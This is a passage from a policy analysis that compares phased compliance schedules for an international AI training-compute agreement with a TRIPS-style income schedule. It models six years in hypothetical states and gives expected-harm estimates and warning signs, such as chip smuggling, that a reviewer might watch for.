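| Security of model weights | Protection of every covered model | The state's own auditors | The developer hires a recognised auditor | Places on audit courses | Month 48 | The developer moves the weights abroad |
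| Model testing | No release without a recognised test | The state's own laboratory | A foreign laboratory does the tests | Posts in an established laboratory | Month 48 | The developer withdraws the model |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents, within days | Minor incidents and near misses | Developers keep dated records of them | Software and a standard form | Month 72 | Inspectors read the developer's records |
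| Product rules | Rules against harm that starts in the model | Nearly everything else | No repeal of rules that protect people abroad | Model laws | Month 72 | Public notice |

The interim duty for minor incidents is modelled on the TRIPS mailbox. Nobody has to analyse the records during the delay, but a regulator can read them afterwards. Product rules carry the weakest penalty because a state that neglects them mostly harms its own people.

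If a state's own institution is not ready on time, the outside body continues its work. Extensions follow the procedure proposed earlier, which requires a year's notice, a technical report and two separate majorities.

### Six years under the draft

In the first year, the three states with large clusters do most of the work. Mardia's operator declares that a bank in another country owns the chips it runs. Alvania's two developers may each finish a large training run that they began before negotiators published the final text, but they must keep the weights private until the outside body has reviewed the models. Rovia hires foreign inspectors at its own expense. Pelu expands its office from four people to ten.

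At the end of the year, the technical body reviews the 100-chip limit. If the computation needed for a given result has fallen by two-thirds, the limit would have to fall to 33 to be as strict as before, and Pelu would lose its delay without having bought any chips. The body sets the limit at 50, since 50 chips would still take about two years to match a covered run. Some thresholds may need more frequent changes. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to review training thresholds at least once a year and another to revise them as often as every couple of months. Revisions every couple of months would make a delay almost useless for planning.

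Pelu could also exceed the limit through ordinary local growth. According to The Observer, the head of a Ugandan cloud company told a conference that Uganda needs to increase its GPU capacity nearly 12-fold within a year. The same growth would give Pelu about 480 chips.

In month 15, a foreign company offers Pelu a $1.5 billion, 40-megawatt data centre with 50,000 H100 equivalents. Such an offer is plausible because training does not require quick exchanges with users, so companies can put it thousands of miles away, wherever power and land are cheap (Fortune, 2025). iAfrica describes a real plan for a $1.2 billion, 100-megawatt AI data centre in Uganda. At the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Abu Dhabi, that budget would equip only about a third of the site.

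Pelu's government issues the building permit in month 18. The permit ends Pelu's delay on small clusters six months early, and inspectors arrive to help register the university's chips. The outside body also assigns three licensing officers there. Pelu's data centre opens at the end of month 36, because Epoch AI's dates for Johor and Abu Dhabi imply about 18 months between clearing the land and opening the first buildings. The fastest builders, who need about four months, could have opened it in month 22.

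The agreement's fund owes Pelu $4 million by month 24 to hire and train 15 more officials. The donors pay nine months late, in month 33. The three outside licensing officers cost $10,000 a week each, or $1.2 million over those nine months, and the donors have to pay that too. When the chips are ready, Pelu's new officials have had only three months of training. The data centre can still open because the outside officers are already there.

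Without the officers, the chips would have to stay off. At $2.50 an hour per chip, the owner would lose $3 million a day in rental income and would have a strong reason to press the government to ignore the rule. The draft therefore assigns the officers when the government issues the permit, without waiting for the donors' money.

Mardia and Rovia have their own recognised authorities by month 48. Rovia needed one badly, because its clusters have grown to two million H100 equivalents, more than the largest site today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.5 million. Pelu misses the date, so the outside officers stay. A 2 per cent levy on the data centre's revenue now pays for them and for more training.

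In month 58, Alvania asks for another year before its developers must report minor incidents and near misses. The government says its reporting system is unfinished. The technical body finds that the software has worked for eight months and that the developers mainly object to rivals learning about their weaknesses. It recommends starting on time, with trade secrets removed from the reports. Most states without large clusters vote for the extension, perhaps hoping for the same favour later. Most states with developers or large data centres vote against it, so it fails in month 66 and the reports begin in month 73.

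The refusal was right, but the draft should not have let Alvania wait six years, because a country with two developers close to the frontier has many near misses that others could learn from. The delay should also have ended once a resident developer completed a covered run.

### The expected harm in Pelu

Before the offer, Pelu's lighter duties appear to do other countries no harm. Its 40 chips would need about eight years to complete a run of 10^25 operations, so nobody trains a covered model there and no foreign developer can move one there. In the earlier formula, *a* and *r* are both zero, so the expected harm is zero however long the delay lasts.

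The 50,000 new chips could complete such a run in little more than two days and reach the 10^27 limit in under eight months. Suppose that Pelu were still exempt from licensing and that companies unable to get a licence at home moved two covered runs there each year. With the earlier invented values, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2 trillion disaster, the expected harm over the three years to the end of the run would be:

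(0 + 2) × 3 × 0.001 × $2 trillion = $12 billion

Under the draft, licensing applies before anyone switches on the chips, so the delay is zero and the formula gives an expected harm of zero. That estimate is too low, because some developers will evade the rules. If one covered run in twenty is unlicensed, Pelu can expect 0.3 unlicensed runs over the three years, with an expected harm of $600 million.

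Negotiators therefore have to apply the formula again when circumstances change. If they had calculated the expected harm only at the start, they could have given Pelu a ten-year exemption from licensing and believed it would add no expected harm.

### The same six years under a TRIPS-style schedule

Now suppose the same events occur, but the agreement sorts states by income and uses the original TRIPS dates. Rovia has one year to comply, Mardia and Alvania have five, and Pelu has eleven. Mardia and Alvania get another five years for the rule that burdens them most, which for Alvania is the limit on training.

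The building permit in month 18 does not affect Pelu's licensing duty, which still begins in month 133. The late $4 million also breaks no rule, because Article 67 sets no amount or date for the help that rich members owe. The standstill clause would stop Mardia and Alvania from weakening their laws but not from adding chips, and it would not bind Pelu.

Alvania's request in the fifth year would need a special waiver, which is a stricter requirement than the draft's. If the other parties refuse the waiver and licensing starts on time in month 61, Alvania's developers will by then have completed 20 covered runs without a licence.

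The next table compares the two schedules on licensing alone. It assumes two covered runs a year in Pelu once the data centre opens, one in Mardia, two in Rovia and four in Alvania. It also assumes that one run in twenty evades the licensing rule where it applies, except in Rovia under the TRIPS-style schedule, where the 30 officials have no outside help and miss one in five.

| State | Covered runs in six years | Unlicensed under the draft | Unlicensed under the TRIPS-style schedule | Expected harm, draft | Expected harm, TRIPS-style |
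|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelu | 6 | 0.3 | 6 | $0.6 billion | $12 billion |
| Mardia | 6 | 0.3 | 5.05 | $0.6 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Rovia | 12 | 0.6 | 4 | $1.2 billion | $8 billion |
| Alvania | 24 | 1.2 | 20.2 | $2.4 billion | $40.4 billion |
| Total | 48 | 2.4 | 35.25 | $4.8 billion | $70.5 billion |

The ratio between the totals, about 15 to 1, depends heavily on enforcement but not on the guesses about disasters, which affect only the dollar amounts. If a third of runs evaded licensing wherever it applied, the draft would allow 16 unlicensed runs and the TRIPS-style schedule would allow 38, so the ratio would fall to about 2.4 to 1. The numbers of runs are probably too low under both schedules, since a run of 10^25 operations costs only about $7 million in rented computing.

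Most of the difference comes from Alvania, which also has the strongest reason to reject the draft. If Alvania stayed outside the agreement and its developers carried on as before, the expected harm under the draft would rise to $50.4 billion, and the draft would lose about 70 per cent of its advantage. Denying Alvania new chips would reduce this harm, though it already has 400,000. Negotiators should therefore spend more on supervised computing time for Alvania than on anything they offer Pelu.

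The TRIPS-style schedule is easier to understand, needs no permanent staff of foreign licensing officers, and gives governments their dates from the start. For product rules, where delays do little harm abroad, it would work about as well as the draft.

Income is also an unreliable way to sort states. The foreign-owned data centre would barely raise Pelu's income per person, but a new census could change the figure substantially. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) attributes Togo's move up an income group mainly to new census results, which reduced its estimated population by 11.7 per cent. The same correction would raise Pelu's income per person from $1,000 to about $1,130 without making anybody richer. At that income, Pelu could no longer join the UN's list of least developed countries, though it would not yet meet the income criterion for leaving it.

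Even a country that is leaving the list would keep its exemption for a long time. Uganda met the exit criteria for the first time in the 2024 review and will be reviewed again in 2027, according to UN DESA (2025). If it passes, it would normally leave the list several years later, and by then the planned 100-megawatt data centre could have been open for some time.

### Signs that the schedule is failing

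An outside reviewer would not know how many runs had evaded licensing, so they would have to rely on indirect signs. The alarm levels below are suggestions, which the parties should adjust once they have a year or two of data.

| Sign | Alarm level | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New clusters gather in exempt states | States using a delay receive over 1 per cent of the computing power added worldwide in a year | Cheap electricity may explain the growth; one dangerous cluster may be too small to raise the alarm |
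| Parties extend delays without proper review | Any vote without a published technical report; over a fifth of extensions longer than the report advised | Reports can be a formality; weak states may be afraid to ask |
| Donors do not pay for promised help | Over 20 per cent unpaid 90 days after the due date | Donors can promise very little, or pay on time for useless courses |
| Interim reports are missing | Over 10 per cent more than 60 days late, or two missing in a row from a state with a large cluster | Empty reports can arrive on time; a small, honest office may be late |
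| Trade records disagree | Exporters' and importers' counts of chips differ by over 5 per cent | Customs officers may classify the same goods differently; a smuggler may keep both counts low |

The first alarm would probably miss Pelu. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google holds about five million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of around 20 million. Pelu's 50,000 would be 0.25 per cent of that. The reviewer should therefore also list every exempt state that approves a cluster above its limit, even if the cluster is small by world standards.

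Counting clusters by country has other weaknesses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's users are not necessarily in the country where it is located, because many can be rented remotely. A rise in Pelu's count might reflect a Pelu university's new machine or an unlicensed developer abroad, and the reviewer would need customer records to tell which. Satellite images and company announcements give only approximate sizes. Epoch AI finds sites below 100 megawatts harder to track, and about 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. With the same margin, an estimate of 50,000 chips in Pelu would usually mean a true figure between 36,000 and 70,000. That would show that Pelu has passed a limit of 100, but not whether a few thousand chips are missing from the register.

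Trade records can reveal missing chips if the reviewer has figures from both countries. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A reviewer with only the Malaysian figure would have seen less than a sixth of the trade China reported.

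Written records are poor evidence by themselves that an extension was justified. Bangladesh's extension followed a detailed expert assessment but was longer than the experts had supported. Comparing each decision with the experts' advice would reveal such cases, unless the experts began to recommend whatever they expected the parties to approve.

To assess whether promised help has worked, the reviewer should count trained officials as well as payments, and check a year later whether those officials still work for the regulator. Pelu could receive all its money on time but lose its 15 new officials to the company that runs the data centre. It would then become more dependent on foreign licensing officers, and the payment figures would not show it.

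In the six-year run under the draft, the alarm for unpaid help would go off in month 27, six months before the donors paid. Under the TRIPS-style schedule it could never go off, because the donors would not have promised a specific sum by a specific date. Pelu would also owe no interim reports, and it would not have to register the data centre's chips until its eleven years were over. A reviewer would have little evidence except satellite images and other countries' export records.
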